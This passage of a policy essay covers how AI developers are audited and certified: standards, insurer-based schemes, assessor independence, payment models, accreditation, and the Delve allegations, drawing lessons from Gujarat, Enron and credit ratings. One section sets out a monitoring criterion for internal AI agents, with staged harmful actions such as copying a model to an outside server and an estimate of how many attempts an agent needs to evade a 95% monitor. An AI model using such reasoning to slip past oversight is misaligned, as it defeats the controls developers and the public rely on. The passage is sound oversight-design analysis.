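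If the standards fall short, the Commission can write "common specifications" itself. It said in February that it had no plans to do so, but would reconsider if it found the finished standards inadequate. Academics quoted in the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn* would like the Commission to write them, using a more open process than the standards bodies do.

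One can test the charge of capture by reading the risk-management draft itself instead of looking at who took part in drafting it. According to DIN's summary, the draft requires providers to set objective criteria for which risks are acceptable, but does not specify acceptable levels. So a company that makes software for ranking job applicants would decide for itself how much unfair rejection is tolerable, and then show that its product stays within that limit.

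ISO 14971, the long-established risk standard for medical devices, takes the same approach, so corporate lobbying is not necessarily to blame. Critics of the process, including Corporate Europe Observatory, argue that engineers on a private committee should not decide how much discrimination society should accept. They have a point, but the AI Act doesn't decide this either. It says only that the remaining risk must be acceptable. When neither the legislator nor the committee sets a limit, the company sets its own. A notified body usually examines that choice for medical devices, but under the AI Act the maker of hiring software will normally assess itself.

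### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

ISO/IEC 42001, on AI management systems, is the SC 42 standard that AI companies most often advertise. It sets requirements for how an organisation runs its AI work. Management must adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities. Staff must assess the risks of the organisation's AI, decide how to treat them, and consider the effects on individuals and society. The organisation must then monitor the results, audit itself, have senior managers review the findings, and correct any problems.

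An annex lists 38 controls on matters such as data quality, documentation and incident reporting. The company does not have to adopt them all. It writes a "statement of applicability", where it lists the controls it uses and explains why it left out the rest. It also defines which parts of its business the certificate covers. An outside certification body checks all this.

Suppose Anthropic, which holds the certificate, trains a new Claude model that turns out to be much better at designing pathogens. The certifier can check that Anthropic has a procedure for assessing this risk, that someone is responsible for it, that staff carried out the assessment and that managers reviewed it. The standard doesn't require the certifier to test the model, and it sets no limit on how good the model may be at designing pathogens.

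That kind of check is still useful. A company without an incident procedure or a named person in charge of risk is unlikely to be handling its models well, and the certification process should reveal that either is missing.

The Commission considered whether ISO/IEC 42001 could be used for the AI Act's rules on quality management and ruled it unsuitable. Its main objection was that, in its reading, the standard deals with risk to the organisation, whereas the Act deals with risk to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. A hiring tool that rejects older applicants, for example, may harm thousands of people while posing little risk to its maker, as long as nobody finds out. The Commission's refusal is also some evidence against the claim that Europe simply accepts whatever industry-heavy committees produce.

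### AIUC-1 and the insurer's interest

Insurers have also begun writing criteria. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an American start-up, publishes AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents. TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026) describes about 50 requirements, modelled partly on SOC 2, the standard American accountants use to examine how service companies protect data. The first policy covers ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, against data leaks and financial losses from an agent's false statements.

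In theory, an insurer that pays when a certified agent fails has a reason to be strict that an ordinary certifier lacks, because it will lose money if its standard is too easy. Fire insurers helped improve building safety in much the same way.

*AIUC-1 Explained*, by Mindgard, a company that sells AI security testing, points out that AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors who certify companies against it, and underwrites insurance priced on it. AIUC reportedly underwrites as an agent for licensed insurers such as Beazley, which issue the policies. If it works on the usual terms for such agents, it earns commission on the policies it sells while the insurers bear most of the losses. An easy standard would then bring AIUC customers straight away, and most of the resulting losses would fall on the insurers. They could withdraw if claims mounted, but only after those losses had occurred.

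Even a perfectly motivated insurer has little financial reason to demand protection against a harm that its policy excludes, or one too large for any policy to pay for. AIUC-1 may therefore become quite effective at stopping a customer-service agent from inventing a refund policy, but do little about the frontier-model risks that people worry about most.

AIUC has close ties to the industry and to people who write about auditing it. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann invested in AIUC's $15 million first funding round. Two AIUC staff members are among the many co-authors of Brundage and colleagues' paper, which recommends that governments require frontier developers that sell to them to have explicit AI insurance. These ties don't make the standard bad, and it is winning acceptance. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, welcomes a joint offering with the American accountants'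 institute, the AICPA, that combines a SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1 certification and retests agents every quarter. Quarterly retesting suits AI better than an annual visit. Desai's own firm sells AI assurance, so she too gains if the market grows.

### Should government set outcomes or methods?

Governments can set the criteria themselves, and in 2026 American policymakers and companies disagreed about what kind they should set. Outcome standards specify how safe a system must be, while method standards specify how an auditor must examine it.

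New York's hiring law requires auditors to calculate impact ratios but sets no minimum ratio. An employer whose tool passes women at half the rate of men can publish a ratio of 0.5 and still comply with the audit requirement, though it may be liable under discrimination law.

Even a strict and specific outcome standard needs a sound method for showing that a product meets it. In aviation, American regulators require a catastrophic failure of an aircraft system to be "extremely improbable", which their guidance interprets as about one in a billion flight hours. Boeing did not apply that limit to a mistaken MCAS activation, because its analysts assumed that pilots would react quickly and so put the failure in a milder category with a looser limit.

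The federal proposals differ on whether government should set the safety outcomes or only the audit methodology, according to Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*. Fathom is an interested party, having spent two years promoting independent verification organisations, the private assessors that government would license. By its account, the bipartisan draft bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June 2026 and Anthropic's policy framework would both have the government's AI standards centre, then called CAISI, set the safety outcomes. OpenAI's blueprint would have the centre set only the audit methodology. Fathom sides with the bill and Anthropic because outcome standards "fix what 'safe enough' means".

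OpenAI's position has respectable arguments behind it. Nobody has a settled way to measure how much a model helps a would-be poisoner, and a limit written today could be obsolete by the time it takes effect. Officials who set limits can also face political pressure to make them weak, and a weak official limit may be worse than none because companies can use it to deflect criticism. Starting with methods would at least make results comparable across companies.

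Still, leaving out the outcome does more harm than leaving out the method. A competent independent assessor can devise a test for an outcome the government has set, but an assessor given only a method can measure the danger precisely and still have no authority to call it too high, which leaves that decision to the developer. This is a reason to prefer outcomes wherever anyone can state them sensibly, and to treat a methods-only rule as temporary. Connecticut is trying a version of the outcome approach in a voluntary pilot, authorised in May, in which the state sets safety outcomes and independent experts check whether products meet them.

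### One risk, two criteria

The Commission's checklist for reviewing standards gives a fair idea of what makes a criterion checkable. The wording should leave no room for arbitrary choices, and the tests should be reproducible and show compliance in an objectively verifiable way. Take the risk that a developer's own AI agents do something harmful inside the company, such as copying a model to an outside server, without anyone noticing. A vague criterion might read:

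*The developer shall appropriately monitor the AI agents it uses internally.*

A checkable one might read:

*The developer shall log every action of every agent that can change its code or reach its models. The assessor shall stage 59 harmful actions of its own choosing, spread across all teams that use such agents. The monitoring system shall alert a member of staff to every one within an hour, and shall raise alerts on no more than 1% of ordinary actions.*

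Suppose a company monitors its coding agents well but has forgotten its research agents, so it catches about 70% of harmful actions overall. Under the vague criterion, it shows the auditor a monitoring policy, a dashboard and the minutes of a monthly review. The auditor may have doubts, but "appropriately" gives no firm ground for failing the company, so the company passes. Under the checkable criterion, the company would miss about 18 of the 59 staged actions, and the auditor could list the missed actions.

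The number 59 was chosen because a system that catches 95% of harmful actions has just under a 5% chance (0.95⁵⁹) of catching 59 in a row, and a worse system has a smaller chance. Catching all 59 is therefore good evidence that the true rate is above 95%, provided that the staged actions resemble the ones that matter. Without the limit on false alarms, a system that raised an alert on everything would pass. The requirement to cover all teams keeps the company from offering only its best-guarded team.

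Someone still has to choose the 95% figure. An agent that made 20 separate attempts would, on average, get one past a system that catches 95% of them, which may be tolerable for small acts of sabotage but not for the theft of a model. If the developer chooses the figure, it can first test its system privately, find that it catches 70% of attempts, and write 65% into its framework.

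## Choosing and paying the assessor

Precise criteria achieve little if the company can pick an assessor who applies them leniently. In most industries, the company being assessed chooses its assessor, agrees the fee and decides whether to rehire the assessor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) wrote in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that they knew of no audit market that worked otherwise.

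### Why assessors lean towards the client

This arrangement can bias the result even if the assessor is honest. Suppose a developer has promised that its monitoring catches 95% of harmful actions by its AI agents, and the monitoring catches 94 of the 100 that an assessor stages. The assessor could fail the company, or she could decide that two of the six missed actions were unrealistic, exclude them, and pass it with 94 out of 98. Both decisions are defensible, but failing the company means weeks of argument and perhaps the loss of next year's contract.

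Even if money never influenced any individual assessor, some would read ambiguous evidence more generously than others. Companies that could choose their own assessors would hire the generous ones, and the strict ones would gradually run out of work.

An audit firm that also advises its client is under more pressure to please that client, because it has more income to lose. It may also end up judging its own advice.

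In AI, assessors also need access to models. Brundage and colleagues point out that developers take part in evaluations voluntarily, so an assessor who embarrasses a developer may not get to examine its next model. This risk affects even assessors who take no fees, such as METR. An evaluator of frontier models may have only a handful of companies to study, so losing access to one matters more than losing a client does to an accountant.

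The usual safeguard is a rule that payment must not depend on the findings. This rule is necessary, but it covers only the current contract, and the assessor may hope to be hired again.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on this problem comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. From 1996, a court order required highly polluting plants there to submit a yearly audit. An auditor visited three times a year, measured air and water pollution, and reported to the plant and the state's pollution regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

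The regulator, the auditors and the plants all told the researchers that the audit reports were unreliable, even though the scheme had strong safeguards on paper. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, the regulator recertified audit teams every two years, and auditors who filed false reports could lose their certificates. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (then roughly $480) for an audit, while taking and analysing the samples properly cost about 40,000 at a typical textile plant, so many auditors evidently weren't taking all the samples.

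In 2009, Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to divide 473 plants at random into two groups. The 240 control plants carried on as before. For the other 233, the researchers changed the system in four ways:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditor from a central pool, at a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. The researchers called these visits backchecks.
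- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the backchecks. The more accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The researchers also had the colleges backcheck a sample of control plants, which were audited under the old system. For particulates (soot and dust), auditors reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the legal limit, but the backchecks put the figure at 59%. Auditors reported 73% of plants just under the limit, at 75% to 100% of it, while the backchecks found only 19% in that range. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a plant was within the limit.

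Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report a false pass. They still reported 39% of plants just under the particulate limit, while the backchecks found 14% there, so some false reporting continued. Several audit firms worked in both groups at once and reported higher pollution at the plants under the new rules, so the improvement didn't come from recruiting more honest auditors.

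The plants responded by cutting their average emissions by 0.21 standard deviations relative to the control group. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by J-PAL, the research network behind the experiment, puts the reduction at 28%. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. This is probably because owners of moderately dirty plants had little to fear from an accurate report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the power in over 70% of cases when a plant exceeded a limit more than tenfold, but in under 10% of cases when the excess was less than half the limit.

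The researchers introduced the four changes as a package, so the experiment can't show which mattered most. Some results hint that the accuracy bonus and the backchecks each had an effect. Reported pollution jumped when the bonus began, and auditors became more accurate at control plants after experiencing a backcheck there. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. Auditors could simply pocket a higher fee if nobody checked their work, and backchecks would have less effect if auditors still needed a reputation for leniency to win business.

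The researchers tentatively estimated that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of about $7,300. Gujarat adopted random assignment across the state in 2015. Software makes the assignments, so neither the regulator nor the auditor has any say in who audits whom. The plants still pay for the audits, but at a fixed price.

India's national rules of 2025 copy this only in part. They provide for random selection and bar auditors with earlier consulting or financial ties to a project, according to Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance*. But Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) reports that companies may also hire auditors themselves, and that the rules leave payment to later government guidelines. Perhaps the random draw covers only the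 audits that authorities commission.

### How far the result carries over to AI

The same firms reported differently when someone else hired, paid and checked them. This is the finding that carries over best to AI, because it doesn't seem specific to chimneys or to India. The 80% figure can't be assumed to carry over, because it depends on how bad the old system was, and nobody has measured how often AI assessors report a false pass.

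Random assignment would be harder in AI than in Gujarat, which had hundreds of similar plants and, in the first year, 42 audit firms. Only a few companies build frontier models, and few assessors can examine them, so a random draw might have only three candidates, one of which has just worked for a competitor. A new assessor also needs months to learn a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments longer than a year where auditors have to learn a complicated business. A fixed term of two or three years would probably suit frontier AI.

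Some findings about AI developers would be easy for a second team to check. The team could rescore the same transcripts, reread a selection of logs or, if the developer has kept the exact version of the model, rerun a sample of the tests. Judgments about whether managers take safety seriously are harder to check, because two competent teams could interview the same people and disagree.

Gujarat's plants also had a regulator that could cut off their electricity. An accurate report on an AI developer will change much less if nobody has the power or the will to act on it.

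### Enron and Arthur Andersen

Having a valuable reputation to protect does not always make a large, famous auditor behave better than a small firm selling cheap pollution reports. Arthur Andersen was one of the world's five largest accounting firms when its client Enron, a Texan energy company, collapsed in December 2001 after hiding debts and losses in a network of partnerships.

A U.S. Senate subcommittee that investigated Enron's board found that Enron paid its auditor, Andersen, about $52 million in 2000. About $25 million was for auditing and $27 million for consulting. Andersen also helped design some of Enron's partnerships and charged $5.7 million for advice on two groups of them. Its auditors then had to decide whether Enron was accounting for those deals properly.

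Andersen's staff had many misgivings about Enron's accounting but did not take them to the board. In March 2001, at Enron's request, the firm removed a senior partner, Carl Bass, from his role overseeing the Enron work. Enron had an audit committee, a group of directors whose job included making sure the auditor was independent. Its chairman of more than ten years, Robert Jaedicke, rarely spoke to Andersen outside official meetings. When a senator asked him whether he had ever known an auditor to admit to being too close to management, he said no, and that auditors "would not last very long if they did that".

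Andersen's reputation did not prevent this, and the firm collapsed in 2002. The people who made the decisions may have had different incentives from the firm as a whole. A partner whose career depends on one big client loses a lot if that client leaves, while the damage from a scandal is spread across thousands of colleagues.

### The Sarbanes-Oxley rules and how well they worked

Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which left the company paying its auditor but changed much of the relationship:

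- **Consulting:** an auditor may not sell the company it audits a list of other services, including bookkeeping, valuations, internal auditing and the design of financial systems. Tax advice and some other work remain legal if the audit committee approves them.
- **Rotation:** the lead partner on an audit, and the partner who reviews it, must leave after five years and stay away for five.
- **Cooling-off:** an audit firm can't audit a company whose chief executive or finance chief worked on that company's audit for the firm within the previous year.
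- **Hiring:** an audit committee of independent directors, not the managers, appoints the auditor, sets its pay and oversees its work.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American listed companies, added a rule on how audit partners are paid. Under its *Strengthening the Commission's Requirements Regarding Auditor Independence*, an auditor no longer counts as independent if an audit partner earns money for selling the client other services. A rule about the firm can miss such individual incentives.

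It is hard to say how much each measure achieved, because they were introduced together, along with a new regulator that inspects auditors' work. The consulting ban has the clearest rationale, since it stops a firm from auditing its own designs. It is less certain whether consulting fees bias audits more generally. Two studies from 2002 reached different results. The accounting researchers Frankel, Johnson and Nelson found more signs of manipulated earnings at companies that bought more consulting from their auditors, while DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam found that such fees did not make auditors less willing to warn that a client might fail.

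Rotating auditors looks less effective than its supporters hoped, because a new auditor chosen by the client has the same reasons to please it as the last one. Three former SEC chairmen told Congress that companies should have to change audit firms, not just partners, but the accounting industry lobbied heavily and Congress required only a change of partner. Treasury & Risk's *A New Spin for Audit* (2011) quotes Richard Hatfield of the University of Alabama, who studied both options with two colleagues and saw little to gain from also changing firms. Gujarat's old system limited each audit firm to three years at a plant, and the reports were still largely false.

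The audit committee is the reform AI companies could copy most easily, by having independent directors hire the safety assessor. Enron showed that such a committee achieves little if it doesn't probe. Directors also represent shareholders, who have reason to want a strict financial auditor because they lose money when a company's accounts are false. But if an AI model helps someone attack a power grid, most of the losses fall on people who own no shares in the developer, so a committee that served its shareholders perfectly might still prefer a lenient safety assessor.

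### Credit rating agencies

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay. The company or bank issuing a bond normally chooses and pays the agency, although the investors who buy the bond rely on the rating. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the agencies gave their highest grade to thousands of securities built from risky American mortgages, many of which later defaulted.

Duflo and colleagues cite two studies that link such errors to the agencies' business interests. Griffin and Tang (2011) examined one agency's ratings of collateralised debt obligations (bundles of loans and bonds). The team that monitored the ratings was more accurate than the more business-oriented team that had issued them, and differences between the two teams' assessments predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia (2011) compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by issuers and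 the other by investors. The ratings differed more where the issuer-paid agency appeared to have more business at stake.

Reformers have mostly adjusted the terms of payment. An issuer of mortgage securities could once ask several rating agencies for a preliminary view and pay only the one whose rating it used. In 2008, New York's attorney general got the big agencies to agree that issuers would pay for these reviews up front. In 2010, the Senate voted to have a board assign agencies to such securities, which would have resembled the Gujarat reform. The final law, the Dodd-Frank Act, only required the SEC to study the idea, and the SEC never adopted it.

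Bond issuers still choose and pay the agencies that rate their bonds, even after credit ratings contributed to the 2008 financial crisis. This is a good reason to settle early who chooses and pays the assessors of AI developers, before a large industry grows up around the existing arrangement.

### How much income from one client is too much

A common safeguard limits how much of an assessor's revenue may come from a single client. Brundage and colleagues report that other professions typically treat 10% or 15% as the warning level.

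If an assessor earns $1 million of its $5 million total revenue from auditing one frontier developer, that client provides 20% of its income. To reduce that share to 15%, the assessor would need about $1.7 million more from other clients, for a total revenue of about $6.7 million ($1 million ÷ 0.15). To reduce it to 10%, it would need $5 million more, for a total of $10 million.

An assessor that specializes in frontier AI may be unable to meet a low limit on the share of its revenue that comes from any one client. With five equal clients, it gets 20% from each, and there may not be ten frontier developers willing to pay for a deep audit. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher limit, or that assessors could also work for ordinary AI companies so that they depend less on each frontier developer. The second option seems better, provided the extra work isn't consulting for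 the companies they audit.

A limit on the share of the whole firm's revenue that comes from one client can also miss dependence on that client. Andersen's worldwide revenue was more than $8 billion a year, and Enron provided well under 1% of it, but the Houston office and the partners who ran the account depended on Enron. The same could happen at Accenture. Even if Anthropic's planned $1 billion over five years all went to Accenture, $200 million a year would be only about 0.3% of the firm's revenue of roughly $70 billion. For Faculty, the unit doing the work, it would be an enormous contract. A useful limit would apply to the unit and the lead assessor's pay as well as to the firm, and would count free model access, which doesn't appear in revenue.

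### When honesty pays

The incentives come down to a comparison. An assessor who reports a serious fault risks losing the client's future fees. One who hides it risks a penalty if somebody finds out. On money alone, honesty pays when

*chance of being caught × penalty > chance of losing the client × future fees from that client*

Suppose an assessor earns $5 million a year, including $1 million from a client it expects to keep for three more years. If it thinks a bad report has a 50% chance of ending that relationship, reporting honestly would cost it an expected $1.5 million. Suppose also that the penalty for a false report is losing its licence, and with it three years of total revenue, or $15 million.

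If there is a 5% chance of being caught, the expected penalty is only $750,000, so the lenient report pays. With a 20% chance, the expected penalty is $3 million and honesty pays. The break-even point is 10%. (A fuller calculation would use profits instead of fees, but the logic is the same.)

Raising the penalty helps only up to a point, because a small firm can't lose more than it has. Taking away the client's power to retaliate is often easier. If an outside body assigns the assessor for a fixed term, the chance of losing the work because of a bad report might fall from 50% to 5%. An honest bad report would then cost the assessor an expected $150,000, and a 1% chance of being caught for a dishonest one would be enough to offset that loss.

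Many assessors would report a fault even if doing so lost them money. But a system that relies on this will lose its honest firms first, because they give up income by reporting faults.

### Who else could choose and pay

Appendix G of the paper by Brundage and colleagues lists several alternatives to having the assessed company pay the assessor. The main ones differ in both who chooses the assessor and who pays.

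| Arrangement | Who chooses the assessor | Source of the money | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company pays | The company | The company | The assessor wants the next contract |
| Insurer pays | The insurer | Insurance premiums | Little interest in harms that the policy excludes |
| Pooled fund | The fund's managers | Contributions or a levy on developers | Developers may dominate the fund or leave it |
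| Regulator assigns | A public body | A fixed fee or a levy | Political pressure on the public body |

Insurers could pay the assessor. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) describes how Germany's TÜV inspection bodies began. After a boiler explosion killed someone at a brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure steam boilers. Boiler explosions were local and fairly common, so an insurer could learn to price them. An AI disaster might hit many countries at once, and there is no record of past disasters from which to calculate a premium. Koivula and Tlaie therefore think insurance will work only alongside strong liability laws that make developers responsible for the harm. Insurers also have no particular reason to publish what they find, so they are a poor choice as the only source of funding.

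Koivula and Tlaie would prefer the leading developers to pay into a common fund, which would select and pay the assessors. Each company would contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. That spending was then $19 billion to $100 billion a year per company, so each would contribute about $10 million to $50 million, roughly what a large American company pays its financial auditor. An independent non-profit would run the fund with advice from industry and civil society, rotate the assessors, and give them a protected way to report interference.

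The sums look adequate, but a levy on total spending on computing would treat developers more equally than one on capital spending. Google builds its own data centres, which count as capital spending, whereas developers like Anthropic rent much of their computing power, which mostly doesn't. The larger worry is that funding would be voluntary. Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, to provide the initial money, and a company could stop contributing after a harsh report. A legal obligation to pay would remove that threat.

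**Assignment by a regulator** is the option closest to what worked in Gujarat. The AI Office's power to appoint notified bodies is a small European version. The drawback is that the regulator becomes the client the assessor must please. A government could choose lenient assessors for a national AI champion it wants to succeed, or harsh ones for a developer it has a quarrel with. Random selection from a published list of qualified firms would limit this. The developer should be able to reject a firm because of a specific conflict of interest, such as recent work for a rival, but not because it dislikes the firm's reputation.

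Customers could also pay, especially banks and hospitals that need assurance before using a model. But each would benefit from an audit another had bought, so they would probably buy too few unless they pooled their money or a regulator required it.

These arrangements can be combined, and a compulsory levy with random assignment for a fixed term looks like the best option for frontier developers. The levy removes the company's control over the fee, and random assignment prevents the company from choosing its assessor and leaves the government little say in the choice. Somebody would still need to repeat part of the assessor's work, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat. The evidence is thin, though, and Brundage and colleagues declined to recommend any payment model for this reason, while urging the field to make progress on alternatives by the end of 2026. With a few weeks left, the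 company still chooses and pays the assessor in the largest new arrangement, Anthropic's with Accenture.

As long as companies pay their assessors, they could at least make it harder for themselves to punish one. They could sign multi-year contracts, pay in advance, and give up the right to end a contract because of an unwelcome finding. They could also explain publicly why an assessor left. American listed companies already have to announce a change of auditor and disclose any recent disagreements with the previous one.

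### Shares, donors and advocates

An assessor who receives no fee can still have money at stake. Many of the people best qualified to examine a frontier developer used to work for one and still own its shares. A former employee with $3 million in shares would lose $60,000 if her report delayed a launch and the company's value fell 2% as a result.

Brundage and colleagues think excluding all such people would leave too few experts, so they propose that the lead auditor hold no direct stake in the audited company and that everyone else on the team disclose theirs. Someone who has recently left a developer could work on a narrow technical question instead of leading the audit. A firm might name a figurehead as lead auditor while an expert with a conflict of interest runs the audit, so they also suggest that lead auditors sign their findings personally. Selling the shares is the cleanest solution,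 but former employees of unlisted companies often can't do so at short notice. Ordinary index funds create a milder conflict, since they may include the big technology companies that develop or invest in frontier AI.

An evaluator who hopes to join a developer next year also has a reason to stay on good terms with it, so cooling-off periods would have to cover moves from assessors to developers as well as the reverse. A long ban would shrink an already small pool of qualified people, so a short one combined with a public register of evaluators' past employers may be more realistic.

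Donations make an assessor less dependent on its clients, but donors can have interests of their own. Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, two of the largest donors to AI safety work, were both early investors in Anthropic. Readers of an assessment should be able to find out about such links, though the links don't show that any organisation the two men support has been lenient with the company. Philanthropy is also unpredictable, as Koivula and Tlaie note, and a non-profit with only two or three donors depends heavily on each of them.

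Those who argue for more auditing often stand to gain from it. The paper by Brundage and colleagues has dozens of contributors, including staff of METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and the testing company UL Solutions, all of which could win work or influence if governments adopted its recommendations. Established professions also defend requirements they profit from. *SEC audit rule rollback puts $400m in accounting fees at risk* (Umesh, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that American accounting firms are trying to save more than $400 million in fees, which they could lose if the SEC relaxes some of the rules that followed Enron. The accountants may be right that the rules protect investors, but legislators should take an auditor's financial interest into account when it estimates how much auditing the public needs.

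## Licensing and supervising the assessors

An assessor with no financial reason to be lenient may still be incompetent, and its clients may never find out. Shea Brown, who runs the AI assurance firm BABL AI, says in Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* that clients "can't really tell who's legitimate and who can actually do the work". According to Fathom, a Fortune 100 company that needs an AI system evaluated simply calls one of a handful of well-known assessors. Reputation is a poor substitute for a licence because relying on it keeps out capable newcomers, and because it can be undeserved. Arthur Andersen kept its good reputation long after its work on Enron no longer justified it.

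In older industries somebody supervises the assessor, usually in one of these ways:

| Design | Example | What the supervisor examines | Strongest sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accreditation | ANAB, which accredits Schellman | Procedures, staff records, a few client files, and some audits in progress | Withdrawing the accreditation |
| Public designation | EU member states and their notified bodies | Independence, staff and procedures, mostly before the assessor starts work | Withdrawing the right to do the assessments |
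| Public inspection | The US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board | The evidence behind finished audits | Fines and a ban on auditing listed companies |

### The accreditor's rulebooks

An accreditor judges a certification body against a published standard, which is ISO/IEC 17021-1 for bodies that certify management systems. Under this standard, the client's fee counts as a threat to the certifier's impartiality, but it is allowed, with restrictions on what else the certifier may do. A certifier can't sell advice on setting up management systems, and it can't carry out a certified client's internal audits. If it has carried out internal audits for another company, it should wait two years before certifying that company. It may not hint that certification will be faster or cost less if the client hires a particular consultant. Whoever decides whether to grant the certificate must not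 have taken part in the audit.

ISO/IEC 17065 is the equivalent for bodies that certify products. They must not design, make, sell or maintain the things they certify. They also need a mechanism, often a committee, that oversees their impartiality and isn't dominated by any single interest. If managers ignore its advice, it may take the matter to the accreditor or the authorities. A certificate for a developer's way of working falls under the first standard, while a certificate that a particular model stays below some danger limit would fall under the second.

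Neither standard was written specifically for AI. In July 2025, ISO and the IEC filled part of that gap by publishing *Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of artificial intelligence management systems* (ISO/IEC 42006). It adds to the first of the two standards, setting further requirements for bodies that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001. Schellman had certified Anthropic against that standard six months before ISO/IEC 42006 was published.

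The final draft, from January 2025, bars a certifier from advising its ISO/IEC 42001 clients on AI, information security, data protection or risk management. The certifier also can't act as a client's outside data protection officer or carry out its internal audits, even if they are called inspections. It may teach public courses using generic material. During an audit it may point out a weakness, as long as it doesn't recommend a specific remedy.

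The draft also requires the certifier to define what its people must know to plan an audit, carry it out, and review the result. The audit team must collectively understand the client's technology and its use, such as image recognition or fraud detection, but no single auditor needs all of that knowledge. These requirements are sensible, but the certifier decides how deep the knowledge must be, so how well they work depends largely on whether the accreditor can recognise a standard that is too low.

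A compulsory annex in ISO/IEC 42006 governs how long an audit must take. In the draft, the calculation starts from the number of people involved in building and running the client's AI. Minimum times are useful because they stop certifiers from competing by doing less work, as the pollution auditors in Gujarat did when their fee didn't cover the sampling. But headcount may be a bad guide to how long a frontier developer's audit should take, because a team of 20 that directs thousands of AI agents could need more of an auditor's time than a department of 500.

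The certifier must also carry insurance in proportion to its clients' revenue. Under the draft, this insurance covers damage that arises because a client was breaching ISO/IEC 42001 while certified, but it is not product liability cover. If a certified company's model helps somebody carry out an attack, the policy probably won't compensate the victims.

AI companies help to set their own requirements through SC 42, the committee that wrote ISO/IEC 42001. The same committee wrote ISO/IEC 42006, which sets the requirements for their certifiers. Even so, the draft of ISO/IEC 42006 looks fairly strict about conflicts of interest.

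### What happens on an accreditor's visit

The accreditor first reads the certifier's procedures and its analysis of threats to its impartiality. Its assessors then visit the certifier's office and examine some client files. In each file they can check whether the auditors had the right training and spent the required number of days, and whether someone other than the auditors made the certification decision. They also interview staff and read complaints.

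Accreditors also watch the certifier's auditors at work on a client's premises, which they call witnessing. This can teach an accreditor more about an auditor's competence than training certificates can. For example, if an AI company shows an auditor its procedure for handling incidents, a good auditor would ask to see the last five incidents and follow one of them through, instead of just recording that the procedure exists.

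When the accreditor finds a problem with a certifier, it sets a deadline for correction and can suspend or withdraw the certifier's accreditation. Under ISO/IEC 17011, the international standard for accreditors, the accreditor must return at least every two years and fully reassess the certifier at least every five. Accreditors from different countries also review one another.

Accreditation is a limited check because auditors know when an accreditor is watching them, and the accreditor doesn't normally repeat their work. The certifier also pays the accreditor, which creates the same conflict of interest as when a company pays its certifier. EU law reduces this conflict by allowing each country only one national accreditor, which must not operate for profit. In the United States, several accreditors compete for certifiers' business.

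A small random sample of files is much better at catching widespread misconduct than favouritism towards a few clients. Suppose a certifier has 200 clients and passes half of them without a proper assessment. An accreditor who reads five files at random has a 97% chance of seeing at least one of the bad ones. If the certifier is lenient only with its ten most valuable clients, the chance falls to about 23%. Favouritism towards a few big clients is the more likely danger in frontier AI, so an accreditor should always include the largest developers' files in its sample.

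Patrick Sullivan of A-LIGN, a compliance firm that needs accreditation for its certification work, told Fathom that accreditors make sure that "everyone is playing the game by the right rules". They can do this only if rules exist. Rumman Chowdhury, who now runs the start-up Humane Intelligence PBC, said in the same article that she helps clients define what "good" means in every engagement. An accreditor could check that she followed her own procedure, but would have no common standard for judging whether the test was hard enough.

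### The allegations against Delve

Accusations against Delve, an American start-up, show how a chain of private checks might fail. Delve sells software that helps companies, many of them AI start-ups, prepare for security and privacy audits such as SOC 2. In March 2026 an anonymous writer who claimed to have worked for one of its customers published a long attack on the company.

The writer alleged that Delve gave customers ready-made evidence, including records of board meetings and security tests that never took place. The writer also alleged that Delve drafted the auditors' conclusions before any auditor had looked at the customer, and that it sent customers to audit firms that signed whatever they received. According to the post, nearly all of several hundred leaked draft reports shared the same wording.

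Delve denied this, saying that it provides templates and automation but does not issue audit reports, and that independent licensed auditors reach their own conclusions. In April, Delve and Y Combinator, the start-up programme that had backed it, ended their relationship.

The post, the denial and the split are on the public record, but they don't establish that anybody fabricated evidence. Investors leave companies for many reasons, and shared wording is ambiguous because honest auditors also use standard text. To settle the matter, an investigator would have to compare the reports with what the customers did.

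Even on Delve's own account, the arrangement deserves a supervisor's attention. A software company that organises a customer's evidence and introduces the customer to an auditor has influence over both the evidence and the auditor. The auditor may never have promised the customer anything, but it will want the software company to keep sending it work. Because each customer sees only its own report, it takes a supervisor who compares reports across an auditor's clients to notice that a hundred of them received the same one.

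The existing supervision of SOC 2 work is not well suited to assessors of AI developers. Licensed American accountants issue the reports, and another accounting firm normally reviews a sample of their work every three years. The firm under review chooses and pays the reviewer.

### Designation under the EU AI Act

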